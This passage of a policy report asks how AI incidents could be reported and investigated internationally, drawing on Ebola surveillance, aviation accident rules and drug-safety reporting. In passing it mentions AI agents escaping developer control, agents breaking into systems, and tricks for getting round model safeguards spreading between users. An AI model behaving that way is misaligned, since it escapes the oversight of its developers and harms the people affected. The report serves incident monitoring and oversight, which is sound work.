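| Chan and colleagues | 281 worldwide, 1996–2009 | Earliest recorded discovery | 23 | 32 from the start, to the public |
| Kluberg and colleagues | 347 worldwide, 1996–2014 | Earliest recorded discovery | 20 | 32 from the start, to the public |
| Impouma and colleagues | 296 in Africa, 2017–2019 | National authorities learned of it | 8 | 3 from detection, to WHO |
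| Bochner and colleagues | 41 in five countries, 2018–2022 | First record in any system | 6 | 0 from detection, to a health authority |
| Moussana and colleagues | 83 in Africa, 2024 | First patient reached a health facility | 4 | 0 from detection, to national level |

The falling numbers in the table exaggerate the progress, because the later studies often stop the clock at an easier point.

Monitoring that relies on outside staff can also weaken when those staff leave. After the West African Ebola epidemic, WHO placed staff in Sierra Leone's districts and then withdrew many of them. The share of suspected outbreaks and similar events that officials reported within 24 hours fell from 92% in 2016 to 81% in 2017. *Revitalization of integrated disease surveillance and response in Sierra Leone* gives the reduced support as a likely reason.

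Rich countries have trouble detecting outbreaks that are spread thinly over a large area. MDedge's *Widespread infection outbreaks pose biggest detection challenge* reports an analysis of 101 outbreaks among people and animals in the United States between 1998 and 2008, which took a median of 13 days to detect. Outbreaks confined to one part of the country took 8 to 11 days, while those that spanned several took 35 days. One Salmonella outbreak went undetected for 492 days. The country had a national laboratory network that compared the genetic fingerprints of bacteria, but a few cases in each of many places did not look unusual to anyone.

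### Two Ebola epidemics that spread unrecognised

The strongest case for national monitoring capacity comes from Guinea. In December 2013 a two-year-old boy, the probable first patient, died in the village of Meliandou. Guinea had no recent experience of Ebola, and health workers at first suspected more familiar diseases such as cholera. A laboratory in France identified the virus in March 2014, about three months later. The epidemic killed over 11,000 people in West Africa before it ended in 2016.

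But Guinea was responsible for only part of the delay. WHO did not declare an international emergency until August 2014, more than four months after the laboratory result. A better clinic in Meliandou might have saved three months, but it could not have shortened this later delay. Hamblion and colleagues acknowledge that WHO itself was late in detecting, responding to and communicating about the epidemic, and that governments created its emergencies programme as a result.

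The Democratic Republic of the Congo had far more experience when it declared its seventeenth Ebola outbreak on 15 May 2026 (Xinhua, *DR Congo Ebola outbreak may have begun in February*, 2026). Genetic sequencing led by a Congolese virologist later indicated that the virus had been spreading since February. Bagalwa and Banchereau (2026), in *WHO says Congo's fast-moving Ebola outbreak started months before it was declared*, report two reasons for the delay. Health workers mistook some early cases for malaria or typhoid, and the first tests looked for the common type of Ebola rather than the rare Bundibugyo type that caused this outbreak.

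Congo had skilled virologists, a long history with Ebola and a legal duty to report it, but still lost about three months. WHO's news-scanning platform, which draws on thousands of sources, did not prevent the delay. Researchers still disagree about exactly when the epidemic began, according to allAfrica's *Congo's Ebola Epidemic May Have Gone Undetected for Months* (2026). By 17 November, WHO (2026) had counted more than 11,000 cases and 5,400 deaths. Nobody can say how many of those deaths an alarm in March would have prevented, because rebel threats, strikes by unpaid health workers and the lack of an approved vaccine also hampered the response.

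The mistaken tests are the detail most relevant to AI. A test for the wrong virus comes back negative, which is more misleading than no result because it gives doctors a reason to look elsewhere. In the same way, a passed English-language safety test gives investigators a reason to rule out the fever-syrup chatbot.

### Whether capacity scores predict performance

Governments grade their own core capacities every year, and 191 of the 197 states bound by the Regulations did so in 2025, according to Ramakrishnan. A ministry may grade itself generously to look competent, or harshly to attract aid. A state can also invite outside specialists for a Joint External Evaluation, which scores it from 1 to 5 on dozens of indicators.

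Even an honest score may measure the wrong things. Bochner and colleagues compared the external evaluation with 291 factors that had helped or hindered officials in their 41 events. Forty of these factors matched no indicator, including fighting, remote terrain, poor mobile coverage and people's distrust of health services. Of the factors they could place on the 1-to-5 scale, 81% required a score of 4 or 5. By that measure, a country with a respectable 3 still lacks much of what it needs to raise a timely alarm.

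COVID-19 tested the scores. The Global Health Security Index, another set of ratings, had ranked the United States first and the United Kingdom second in 2019, and both then suffered very heavy losses. Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022) compared 177 countries in *The Lancet* and found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and rates of infection or death. Trust in government and in other people predicted these rates better. But when Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023) used estimates of excess deaths and adjusted for the age of each population in *BMJ Global Health*, higher scores on the index were associated with lower mortality.

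Both studies measure COVID-19 deaths, which are the wrong outcome for judging early warning. Most of those deaths occurred long after every government knew about the outbreak, so they reflect lockdowns, vaccines and public trust more than the speed of detection. The results are a good reason not to treat a high score as proof of safety, but they do not show that laboratories and trained nurses have no effect on how soon an outbreak is detected, and the detection studies suggest otherwise.

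AI capacity indices deserve at least as much suspicion, because they mostly record whether a country has a policy or an institution. A more informative measure would be the number of days between the first harm and the first report. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) calculated a similar measure for 75 incidents with self-driving cars in the AI Incident Database and found a mean delay of 170 days. A few very late reports can inflate a mean, so this figure is not directly comparable with the medians for outbreaks. Even so, the delay is long for car crashes, which are among the easiest AI incidents to see.

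### What carries over to AI

An unconditional list of reporting triggers would also work well for AI incidents. Gomez and colleagues' procedure already has one, which includes loss of control. Thailand's experience suggests that such a list could speed up reporting once a developer has recognised the event. Recognising an AI incident would be harder than recognising polio, which a laboratory can confirm or rule out. Two engineers can look at the same log and disagree about whether an agent escaped its developer's control or merely followed a badly written instruction.

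WHO's right to act on outside reports, and governments' duty to answer them, would also be worth copying. No international body can currently take a rumour about an AI system to a government and expect a reply within 24 hours. A body for AI incidents would have to send its requests to the host state or the developer as well as to the country where the harm occurred, because that country may have no access to the model. It would also need local contacts to check reports, as WHO's country offices do, because otherwise it could only collect newspaper articles.

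Officials could report some AI harms through the health system's existing channel. WHO looks for threats to health of any kind, and the events that Bochner and colleagues studied included chemical poisoning. If several children in two countries took overdoses of fever syrup within a month, a health ministry could reasonably call that unusual and likely to cross borders, which would mean answering yes to two of the questions in Annex 2. Officials could notify WHO before anyone knew that a chatbot was involved. The channel would not help with harms unrelated to health, such as a wrongly stopped welfare payment.

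The evidence on where detection fails gives less support for building national AI institutes. Outbreaks were mostly missed in clinics and communities, and few of the obstacles to detection were at the national level. A new national institute would not by itself lead a nurse to suspect that a chatbot's advice had contributed to a poisoning. Adding a question about AI advice to clinics' poisoning forms would cost far less and might catch more cases.

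AI faults spread differently from viruses. An outbreak begins in one place, so for the first few weeks only that country can detect it, and weak monitoring there delays the alarm everywhere. A widely used model's faults reach every country on the day of release, so for faults that anyone might come across, the outbreak studies overstate how much weak national monitoring delays the alarm. The fever-syrup fault is closer to an outbreak because few countries can detect it. But it doesn't spread from child to child, so during a month's delay the number of overdoses each week would stay roughly the same instead of growing. Tricks for getting round a model's safeguards do spread from person to person, so an early alarm is as valuable for them as it is for a virus.

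The most worrying difference between AI incidents and disease outbreaks is that harm from AI is often harder to see. Ebola patients become so ill that their families usually look for help, yet two epidemics still went unrecognised for about three months. Many people harmed by AI, such as a family refused a loan, have no symptoms that would send them to a clinic. Their cases are likely to be scattered, like those in the Salmonella outbreak that took 492 days to find, and no laboratory compares AI cases.

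## Can other states and shared bodies do the work? Evidence from aviation

An airliner can belong to one country, fly for an airline in a second, carry citizens of thirty more and crash in a country that has never investigated an accident. States have therefore had to decide which parts of an air accident investigation other states can take over, and they have 75 years of experience with this division of work. Aviation records also show how often investigations end in a published report, which nobody can yet say for AI incidents.

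### Who investigates a crash

The rules for investigating aircraft accidents are in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, adopted the annex in 1951 and has amended it about twenty times. *Annex 13* (2024) makes the state where the accident happened, called the state of occurrence, responsible for the investigation. The investigation's sole purpose is to prevent accidents, and any proceedings about blame must be separate from it.

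Four other states have a part in the investigation. The state of registry is where the aircraft is registered, and the state of the operator is where the airline has its main office. The states of design and manufacture have authority over the companies that designed and assembled the aircraft. If a Ghanaian airline crashes an Irish-registered Boeing in Liberia, Liberia investigates and must notify Ireland, Ghana, the United States and ICAO as fast as it can, even if it has few details.

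Each of these states may send a representative, who can bring advisers from the airline or the manufacturer. Liberia must let them go to the scene, examine the wreckage, see all the relevant evidence and help to read the flight recorders. If Liberia asks for American help with an aircraft heavier than 2,250 kilograms, the United States must send someone. A country with two investigators and no laboratory can therefore lead an investigation in which foreigners do most of the engineering.

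Liberia may also delegate all or part of the work to another state or a regional organisation. If it neither investigates nor delegates, the other states can ask, in a fixed order, to take over. If Liberia doesn't answer within 30 days, the state that asked should go ahead. But this rule is only a recommendation, and it gives nobody a right to reach the wreckage, so a government can still prevent a proper investigation. ICAO normally takes part only when the responsible state asks, according to its *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13*.

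The annex even covers incidents that the state where they happen doesn't know about. If Liberia is unaware of a near miss over its territory, the state of registry or of the operator must report it to Liberia and to the states of design and manufacture. A similar rule for AI would require the developer's host state to tell the country in the fever-syrup example about an overdose that the country's own health ministry had missed.

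| Deadline | What the state has to do | Force |
|---|---|---|
| "Minimum of delay" | Notify the other states and, for larger aircraft and jets, ICAO | Binding |
| 30 days | Send ICAO a preliminary report, which may be confidential | Binding |
| 30 days | Publish a preliminary report on a crash that attracts heightened public attention | Recommended |
| 30 days, or 60 on request | Give the other states time to comment on the draft, then amend it or attach their comments | Binding |
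| 12 months | Publish the final report | Binding, but only "if possible" |
| Every anniversary until then | Publish a statement on progress and safety issues | Binding |
| 90 days after receiving a recommendation | Say what action will follow, or why none will | Binding |

The recommendation to publish within 30 days is recent. Before the 2024 amendment, states did not have to publish anything until the final report or the first anniversary (ICAO, 2024). Investigators must send safety recommendations abroad at any stage, without waiting for these dates, if they think prompt action is necessary.

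### Crashes, listed events and confidences

Accident investigators handle crashes and the most serious near misses. Annex 13 calls these near misses "serious incidents" and notes that they differ from accidents only in the result. AI laws mostly use "serious incident" for events that have already done harm, so "near miss" is less ambiguous.

Most warnings in aviation come from less serious events, which reach the authorities through mandatory occurrence reporting. Airlines, pilots, engineers and air traffic controllers must report listed events, such as an engine failure, to a national authority. In the EU, they must do so within 72 hours. The authority needs a database and somebody to notice patterns, such as the same valve failing on four aircraft, but it doesn't need accident investigators for this work.

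Confidential schemes collect information that people would otherwise keep to themselves, including their own mistakes. The best known is the US Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA has run since 1976 for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator. NASA removes names before anyone else sees a report, and reporters get some legal protection. Two flights in 1974 had shown the need for such a scheme. A United Airlines crew nearly hit a mountain on the way into Washington and reported the danger to the airline, which warned only its own pilots. Six weeks later, a TWA crew who had not heard about the danger flew into the same mountain, and 92 people died. Wei and Heim count at least eight voluntary FAA programmes today, for groups including flight attendants and airport staff.

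A low-capacity state might manage one of these channels but not the others. Foreign investigators will usually come to a crash if the state lets them, but they won't come to read four thousand routine reports about valves and bird strikes. The second and third channels therefore depend much more on people in the country.

### How low-capacity states perform

ICAO audits its members with up to 790 questions and scores each state by the percentage of applicable questions it satisfies. ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach* gives a global average of about 69% at the end of 2024. Accident investigation had the lowest score of the eight areas, at 56.1%, and had improved least, by 2.6 points in ten years. ICAO notes that it began auditing this area six years later than airworthiness, which scores 82.5%. The later start may explain part of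 the gap but not the slow progress, since audits of air navigation began equally late and its score rose by 9.5 points.

| ICAO region | Accident investigation score, 2014 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Middle East | 62.8% | 68.8% |
| Europe and North Atlantic | 61.7% | 63.5% |
| South America | 66.6% | 62.0% |
| North America, Central America and Caribbean | 64.3% | 55.0% |
| Asia and Pacific | 45.7% | 50.6% |
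| Western and Central Africa | 39.6% | 50.3% |
| Eastern and Southern Africa | 31.3% | 44.1% |

The two African regions started lowest and gained most. More recent figures are similar. In May 2026 AFCAC's *ICAO Global Safety Goals and Abuja Targets in Action* (2026), a presentation by the African Union's civil aviation body, put accident investigation in Africa at 49.6%, and ICAO (2026) gave 51.17% for Asia and the Pacific. These are averages, and scores differ widely between neighbours. Across all audit areas, Côte d'Ivoire scored 93.78%, South Africa has a preliminary 95.12%, and Nigeria rose from 70.23% to a preliminary 91.4%. A poor country can evidently build a good aviation authority, although Nigeria and South Africa have far more air traffic to pay for one than Malawi has.

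ICAO's detailed findings are worse than the averages suggest. Only 44% of states have an independent investigation authority, fewer than a quarter train their investigators properly, and fewer than half have a procedure that reliably produces a public final report within a year.

An audit can give a state credit for a good manual that its staff never use. The International Air Transport Association (IATA), which represents over 370 airlines, counted finished reports instead. IATA (2026) found that states had completed only 63% of their accident reports for 2019 to 2023 as the Chicago Convention requires. The former Soviet states of the Commonwealth of Independent States had the highest rate, at 81%, followed by North America at 78% and Europe at 75%. Asia-Pacific, North Asia, and the Middle East with North Africa were all at 67% or 68%, Latin America and the Caribbean was at 60%, and Africa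 was at 19%.

Africa and Asia-Pacific have similar audit scores for accident investigation, but Africa finishes a fifth of its reports and Asia-Pacific two-thirds. The comparison is loose because ICAO and IATA define their regions differently. ICAO's average also counts a small Pacific island as much as India, while IATA's figure depends on where aircraft crash. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that the audits leave out something important, as the preparedness scores did for COVID-19. Likely candidates are money to finish investigations and a minister's willingness to publish the reports.

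IATA put the worldwide total at 203 investigations, so about 75 lacked a completed report. The missing reports weaken IATA's own statistics. Its experts file an accident under "other end state" when they can't tell what kind it was, and African cases have made up the majority of that category since 2018. Africa publishes the fewest explanations of its accidents, yet it had the highest accident rate of any region in 2025, at 7.86 per million flights against 1.32 worldwide.

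People can learn from an investigation even if its final report never appears. Engineers from the manufacturer who take part can correct a design fault long before any report is published. Without the report, though, people who did not take part, such as those at another airline that uses the same badly lit runway, miss the lessons. For AI, this suggests that a developer could repair its model even if the local ministry never finished its report, but other developers whose models have the same weakness would hear nothing.

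States handle near misses worse than crashes. ICAO found that 38% of states have an effective process for investigating serious near misses, partly because airlines and other companies don't report them promptly. More than half of states lack an accident and incident database fit for analysis, and only 28% have procedures for sending coded data on investigations to ICAO's shared database. Like much of the audit, these figures measure whether a procedure exists and works, so they don't show how many near misses over Chad go unrecorded. They suggest that after 75 years of international rules, most states still can't be relied on for near-miss reports, the kind early warning needs most.

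### Borrowing another country's investigators

The best-known delegated investigation followed the loss of Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine on 17 July 2014, which killed all 298 people on board. Ukraine was fighting a war there, and about two-thirds of the dead were Dutch. Within a week, Ukraine delegated the investigation to the Dutch Safety Board. Separatists who held the crash site gave the flight recorders to Malaysian officials, and a British laboratory read their data. The Board published a preliminary report in September 2014 and a final report in October 2015, about three months later than Annex 13's target.

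Delegating the investigation achieved a great deal. The final report concluded that a Buk missile had brought the aircraft down, which Russia disputed. It also found that Ukraine had enough reason to close the airspace beforehand, so the foreign investigators were willing to criticise the government that had appointed them. But fighting kept them away from the wreckage for months, and their expertise could not make up for the lack of access.

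The Netherlands also had an unusually strong motive to investigate because it had lost 196 people. If a small cargo plane crashes in the Central African Republic and kills its three local crew, a rich country has much less reason to spend fifteen months investigating. The fever-syrup case is similar. No foreign government has lost a citizen, so the ministry might ask several for help without finding one that would lead the investigation.

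### Regional bodies

Shared investigators make sense for states that rarely need them. IATA's count implies about eight accidents a year among African airlines. If these were spread evenly over roughly fifty countries, each country would have a major investigation about once every six years. A team that waited six years between cases would lose its skills, and a finance minister would probably abolish it before that happened.

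Seven West African countries, including Nigeria, Ghana and Sierra Leone, set up the Banjul Accord Group Accident Investigation Agency for this reason. Little information about its work is public. The agency appears to have served mainly as a source of training and support, while Nigeria, by far its largest member, runs its own investigations. Outsiders have had little help in judging such bodies. ICAO's *Insight* (2026) describes a voluntary scheme for assessing regional organisations, which has completed or piloted assessments of four of them, in Central America, West Africa, East Africa and the Pacific. All four oversee airlines and airports, and none is an accident investigation body.

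The Moscow-based Interstate Aviation Committee, which former Soviet states created in 1991, has investigated far more accidents, across much of the region. The region's 81% completion rate is the best evidence in IATA's figures that a shared investigator can get reports finished. But the evidence is not strong, because the region has only about three accidents a year and many are in Russia, which could investigate without a regional body.

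The committee's weakness became plain after an Azerbaijan Airlines jet crashed near Aktau, Kazakhstan, on 25 December 2024, killing 38 people. The aircraft had come under fire over Russia. Azerbaijan's president rejected an investigation by the committee because Russian officials dominated the body. Kazakhstan led the investigation itself and sent the recorders to Brazil, where the manufacturer, Embraer, is based. So a country with limited facilities bypassed its regional body and used Annex 13's participation rules to get help from a state it trusted more.

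An African AI institute could face the same problem if its largest funder were a developer or a member government whose own software had failed. Its members would also still have some work to do. ICAO says that a state that delegates all its investigations still needs its own authority, perhaps with one to three people, to open each case and deal with the organisation that investigates it. For AI, each member would need at least one official who knows whom to call when a nurse reports an overdose.

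### Pressure from rich markets

Rich countries have also pushed weaker aviation authorities to improve. Since 1992 the FAA has rated whether other governments oversee their airlines to ICAO standards. If a country gets the lower rating, its airlines can't add flights to the United States. The EU has used its Air Safety List since 2006 to ban individual airlines, or every airline that a particular government licenses.

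After a series of accidents in Indonesia, the United States lowered the country's safety rating in April 2007 and the EU banned all its airlines that July. Indonesia passed a new aviation law in 2009 and strengthened its regulator. The United States restored the rating in 2016, and the EU removed the last Indonesian airlines from its list in June 2018. The process took about a decade, and nobody can say how much Indonesia would have done without these measures, but they gave its government an economic reason to act.

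ICAO has a milder version of the same tool. It publicly flags a "significant safety concern" when a state lets airlines or others operate without making sure that they meet minimum standards. AFCAC counted 15 such flags in Africa in 2012 and three in 2025. African governments also received help during those years, so the embarrassment of being flagged can't account for the whole decline.

Little of this pressure applies to accident investigation. The FAA rates licensing, flight operations and airworthiness, and the EU mainly considers whether an airline is safe to fly with. A government can leave crash reports unfinished without its airlines losing their flights to the EU. This may help explain why investigation has improved so slowly in ICAO's audits, while the areas that decide market access score higher.

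The method would transfer poorly to AI monitoring. It works because airlines from low-capacity states want to land in New York and Frankfurt. Few of those states sell AI systems abroad, so rich countries have no comparable market access to withhold. Pressure from groups of buyers on developers could work instead, as Mottley suggested in Bridgetown.

### The Boeing 737 MAX, step by step

Two crashes of the same new aircraft model, five months apart, show what happens when less wealthy states warn of a danger and the regulator in the manufacturer's country decides how to respond.

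The first warning was a near miss on 28 October 2018, when a Lion Air 737 MAX flew from Bali to Jakarta with a faulty sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The false reading caused software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manual. The crew stopped the movement by switching off the electric trim, which adjusts the tail, and landed safely. But they did not record in the aircraft's log that they had used the switches, or that a stall warning had shaken the control column for most of the flight.

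The same aircraft took off from Jakarta the next morning with a different crew and crashed into the sea, killing 189 people. Indonesia's investigators later listed the incomplete log entry as one of nine contributing factors. They also found that a workshop in Florida had probably miscalibrated the sensor. The most valuable report would have been two more lines in the logbook from the previous crew, who knew what they had done to save the aircraft.

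Indonesia then followed much of Annex 13. Divers found the flight data recorder three days after the crash, and Indonesian investigators read it in Jakarta with specialists from the United States, Australia and Singapore. Boeing sent airlines a bulletin on 6 November, eight days after the crash, and the FAA issued an emergency order the next day. Indonesia published its preliminary report within a month of the crash and its final report four days before the first anniversary.

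The warning reached Boeing and its regulator, the FAA, quickly. Boeing issued a bulletin and the FAA an order, both reminding pilots of an existing procedure for a runaway trim system. Neither document named MCAS, although Boeing described it to airlines a few days later. In December, an FAA analysis estimated that without a correction, the fault could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the lifetime of the fleet. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software, and no other regulator grounded it either, including those in Europe and Canada, which had plenty of engineers.

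On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157 people. This time, regulators in other countries grounded the model without waiting for the FAA.

| Date in March 2019 | Who acted | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Ethiopian Airlines | Stopped flying its remaining 737 MAX aircraft |
| 11 | China, then Indonesia | Grounded the type |
| 11 | United States (FAA) | Told other regulators that the aircraft was airworthy |
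| 12 | Singapore, Australia, the United Kingdom, the EU and others | Suspended flights |
| 13 | Canada, then the United States | Grounded the type |

Ethiopia had no equipment to read the recorders. It asked Germany, which lacked the software for that new model, and then France, where the recorders arrived on 14 March. By then the United States had grounded the aircraft, so every regulator in the table acted without the recorder data. The first regulators to act had little evidence beyond the fact that two new aircraft of the same type had crashed soon after take-off. Canada and the FAA cited satellite tracking showing that the two flights had followed similar paths, and the FAA also cited evidence from the crash site.

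Ethiopia published a preliminary report on 4 April, within 30 days. The final report came out in December 2022, well over three years after the crash. The American and French investigation agencies objected that it paid too little attention to the crew's performance. The American agency also complained that Ethiopia had linked to an outdated version of its comments instead of attaching the current one. Ethiopia and the United States each had a stake in the findings. Ethiopia's government owned the airline, and its investigators worked within the transport ministry, while the United States had licensed the aircraft.

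The FAA invited nine foreign authorities, including Indonesia's, to join a review of how it had approved the 737 MAX. The review's October 2019 report found that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to judge it properly. The FAA, which other countries had relied on, had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees. The aircraft stayed grounded in the United States until November 2020. The EU cleared it two months later, after its own review, and Chinese airlines didn't return it to regular passenger service until January 2023.

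The case counts against Iradukunda's view that weak national capacity delays warnings, at least for events this visible. Two countries with modest resources produced usable evidence within weeks, with outside help where they needed it. The fatal delay of 132 days between the crashes came after the warning had reached the country best able to act on it. The case fits Wilkinson and colleagues' argument somewhat better, because the party with the most information also had commercial reasons to avoid a grounding. But the FAA's analysts shared their estimate inside the agency, and misjudgement explains at least as much of the delay as secrecy does, because officials there seem to have put too much trust in pilots' ability to manage the fault.

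Confidential reporting did little to shorten the delay. In November 2018 American pilots sent ASRS several complaints about the 737 MAX, and one captain called the manual "inadequate and almost criminally insufficient". Two pilots described the nose dropping just after they engaged the autopilot. MCAS operates only with the autopilot off, so they probably had a different problem. An analyst reading these reports would have learned that pilots were worried, but not which part to fix.

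Dozens of countries relied on another country's certification of the 737 MAX, which saved them the cost of certifying it themselves but meant that they all missed the same fault. After the second crash, they found that they could stop relying on it in a day. Grounding an aircraft takes much less expertise than certifying one. States that rely on a foreign AI institute could miss faults in the same way, but they could also act on their own. A health ministry that can't explain why a chatbot confuses two spoon sizes can still tell clinics to stop using it after a second overdose, even if the developer's regulator disagrees. The ministry may sometimes stop a safe product, but a week without a chatbot will usually be less disruptive than a week without a fleet of aircraft.

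### Where the comparison fails

An airliner crash is easy to recognise, and controllers, families and reporters all notice it quickly. Aviation therefore offers little evidence about recognising incidents, the step that failed in both Ebola epidemics. The fever-syrup overdose is more like the flight from Bali, which landed safely but whose log omitted the important part.

Airliners also carry recorders built to survive a crash, and these end up in the country where the aircraft falls, so even a weak state holds valuable evidence. Ethiopia could choose who read its recorders, and under Annex 13 any other state that had recorder data would have had to hand it over and not disclose it. A chatbot's records often stay on the developer's servers. GovAI's proposal would make developers preserve those records, but it wouldn't by itself give a state such as Ghana a right to read them.

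Every airliner design must be licensed, so each model has a known state of design, whose regulator approved it and can ground it. General-purpose AI models mostly reach the market without any such approval, so even a prompt warning from Accra could reach an office with no power to act on it. AI products are also harder to identify. An aircraft has a serial number and keeps the same design for years, but a developer may change a chatbot between the overdose and the investigation.

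Aviation also has far fewer cases to investigate than AI would. States already struggle to finish their reports on about forty accidents a year. If every wrong AI answer that hurt somebody led to an investigation of this kind, investigators would quickly fall behind. The aviation model suits rare and grave events, such as a break-in by AI agents. Most incidents in a clinic would need something closer to the routine reporting of failed valves.

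For those grave events, Annex 13's participation rules look more useful than its deadlines, which many states miss. The state where the harm occurred would lead, and the host state would have to send an expert, engineers from the developer and the relevant records if asked. The United States and China would have to accept these rules for AI, and neither has shown much sign of doing so. They accepted them for aircraft partly because their own citizens fly over other countries' territory. An American official has a personal interest in why a Boeing crashed in Ethiopia, but much less in why a chatbot gave the wrong dose in a language they don't speak.

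## Can the maker's duty to report replace the regulator? Evidence from drug safety

The side effects of a drug are much harder to recognise than an air crash. A patient may fall ill at home weeks after the first pill, and the doctor may blame the disease instead of the treatment. For decades, governments have required drug companies to pass on reports of such harm, including reports from abroad, as part of pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of medicines after they go on sale. Drug safety is therefore the best available test of GovAI's proposal to make AI developers report.

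### How a report travels

According to *Safety monitoring of the RTS,S/AS01E malaria vaccine*, companies in Ghana must report suspected side effects, while patients and health workers can choose whether to. A nurse who suspects that a drug has harmed a patient can report it by phone, on a paper form or through an app. Almost every clinic and hospital has a contact person who forwards reports to the regulator.

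US federal regulations (eCFR) require a company with a US drug licence to report any serious and unexpected reaction, "whether foreign or domestic", within 15 calendar days of learning about it. Serious reactions include death, a hospital stay and lasting disability. A reaction is unexpected if the drug's official labelling doesn't list it. So a company that hears about a case of deafness in Ghana may have to report it to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US medicines regulator.

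Other large markets have similar rules because regulators and industry agree on standards through an international council, the ICH. The EU's medicines agency, EMA, published the council's revised guideline as *ICH E2D(R1) Guideline on post-approval safety data* (2025), and the FDA published it as *E2D(R1) Post-Approval Safety Data* (2026). The guideline generally gives companies 15 days from "day zero" to report, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. Day zero is when the company first knows of an identifiable patient, a reporter, a suspected drug and a reaction. Nobody has to show that the drug caused the reaction. Gomez and colleagues' procedure for AI incidents is stricter because it discards a case if nobody can confirm that AI was involved.

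National centres send their reports to VigiBase, a global database that the Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden maintains for WHO. WHO's *Department of Regulation and Prequalification* (2026) counts 182 countries in the programme and 44.7 million reports. The EU has sent its reports regularly since 2017, according to EMA's *Transfer of data on suspected adverse reactions to WHO*.

The same case can be reported through several routes. In *Global patterns and trends in spontaneous reporting systems*, Panajotovikj and Mestres (2026) found about 11.1 million reports that were in both VigiBase and FAERS, the FDA's database. An AI database that accepted reports from both clinics and developers would likewise need a way to tell when two reports described the same child.

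### How analysts look for a pattern

A single case of deafness proves little. The database doesn't record how many people took the drug, so analysts can't calculate the risk directly. They can instead compare the share of this drug's reports that mention deafness with the share for all other drugs. The first share divided by the second is the proportional reporting ratio (PRR).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that African countries have sent 20 reports on the malaria drug, of which five mention deafness. They have also sent 1,000 reports on other drugs, of which ten mention it. Then

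PRR = (5 / 20) ÷ (10 / 1,000) = 0.25 ÷ 0.01 = 25

Chance can produce a high ratio when there are few reports, so analysts also calculate a 95% confidence interval. The standard error of the ratio's natural logarithm is

√(1/5 − 1/20 + 1/10 − 1/1,000) ≈ 0.50

and the lower end of the interval is

e<sup>ln 25 − 1.96 × 0.50</sup> ≈ 9.4

Panajotovikj and Mestres count a signal when the lower end is above 1 and there are at least five reports. The invented drug just qualifies, but it would have fallen short if one of the five nurses had been too busy to report.

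Now suppose the drug causes deafness only in people with a parasite found in parts of Africa. The rest of the world has sent another 980 reports on the drug, and ten mention deafness, which is about the usual share.

| Reports searched | On the drug | Of which deafness | On other drugs | Of which deafness | PRR | Lower end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa only | 20 | 5 (25%) | 1,000 | 10 (1%) | 25 | 9.4 |
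| Whole world | 1,000 | 15 (1.5%) | 100,000 | 1,000 (1%) | 1.5 | 0.9 |

An analyst who looks only at the world total will find nothing unusual, even though five nurses in Africa reported the problem. Pooling reports helps detect faults that occur everywhere, but it can hide a local one unless somebody searches that region separately. An AI database would need to be searchable by language for the same reason.

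A signal is only a reason to investigate. About 1.2 million drug-reaction pairs in VigiBase meet Panajotovikj and Mestres's two conditions, so specialists still have to decide which ones deserve attention. The reports also often lack basic details, and only 5.8% give the patient's weight, one of the first things a doctor would want to know about a child's overdose.

### Where the reports come from

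WHO's programme began in 1968 with ten countries, and the first two African countries joined 24 years later (Ampadu, Hoekman and colleagues, 2016, *Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Africa*). By September 2015, Africa had supplied 0.88% of all reports in VigiBase. By October 2023, its share was still only 1.1% (Menang, van Eeuwijk and colleagues, 2025, *Pharmacovigilance processes in low- and middle-income countries*). WHO's figures for 2025 alone are better for Africa but still very unequal. The rates below use rough population estimates.

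| WHO region | Reports in 2025 | Share | Reports per million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americas | 1,678,390 | 52.4% | About 1,600 |
| Europe | 525,969 | 16.4% | About 560 |
| Eastern Mediterranean | 437,230 | 13.7% | About 530 |
| Western Pacific | 269,377 | 8.4% | About 130 |
| South-East Asia | 208,195 | 6.5% | About 110 |
| Africa | 82,059 | 2.6% | About 65 |

WHO places Egypt in its Eastern Mediterranean Region rather than its African Region. The Egyptian Drug Authority recorded 39,767 reports in 2025, three times its 2021 total and about half as many as the whole African Region sent.

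COVID-19 vaccines account for some of Africa's progress. They appear in 13.9% of all VigiBase reports, and African reporting peaked in 2021 and 2022, during the vaccination campaigns. But when Panajotovikj and Mestres removed every report that mentioned these vaccines, Africa's share of the remaining reports was 1.6%, still well above the 2015 figure. Other vaccines' share of African reports also rose, from 6.9% before 2015 to 34% afterwards. Vaccination programmes may be better than ordinary clinics at asking people how they felt afterwards.

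National wealth does not explain which countries report. By August 2022 Eritrea had supplied 7.9% of the African Region's reports and Nigeria 11.5%, although Nigeria has roughly sixty times as many people. Eritrea was also one of the six countries that recorded no disease outbreaks in Impouma and colleagues' study, so a state can evidently monitor well in one field and poorly in another.

FAERS tests the maker's duty more directly, because most of its reports come through companies, which must report serious, unexpected cases from abroad. Excluding COVID-19 vaccine reports, 78.9% of FAERS reports come from the Americas, 13.8% from Europe and 6.2% from the Western Pacific. That leaves about 1% for Africa, South-East Asia and the Eastern Mediterranean, where around half of humanity lives. One reason is that the US rule binds only companies with US licences, and many patients in these regions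 take medicines from other makers. Companies also can't report cases that nobody has told them about.

Malawi shows how much reporting can increase when local health workers notice drug harms. *Challenges and lessons learned from four years of planning and implementing pharmacovigilance* describes a programme in which the drug company GSK and the health charity PATH helped to train and mentor health workers. Malawi produced 22 reports between 2000 and 2016, and 511 in the programme's first 30 months. Training may not explain the whole increase, because Malawi also had no national pharmacovigilance centre before the programme. But the US 15-day rule had applied all along, so the companies' legal duty to report clearly hadn't been enough.

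### Harms that appeared first in poorer countries

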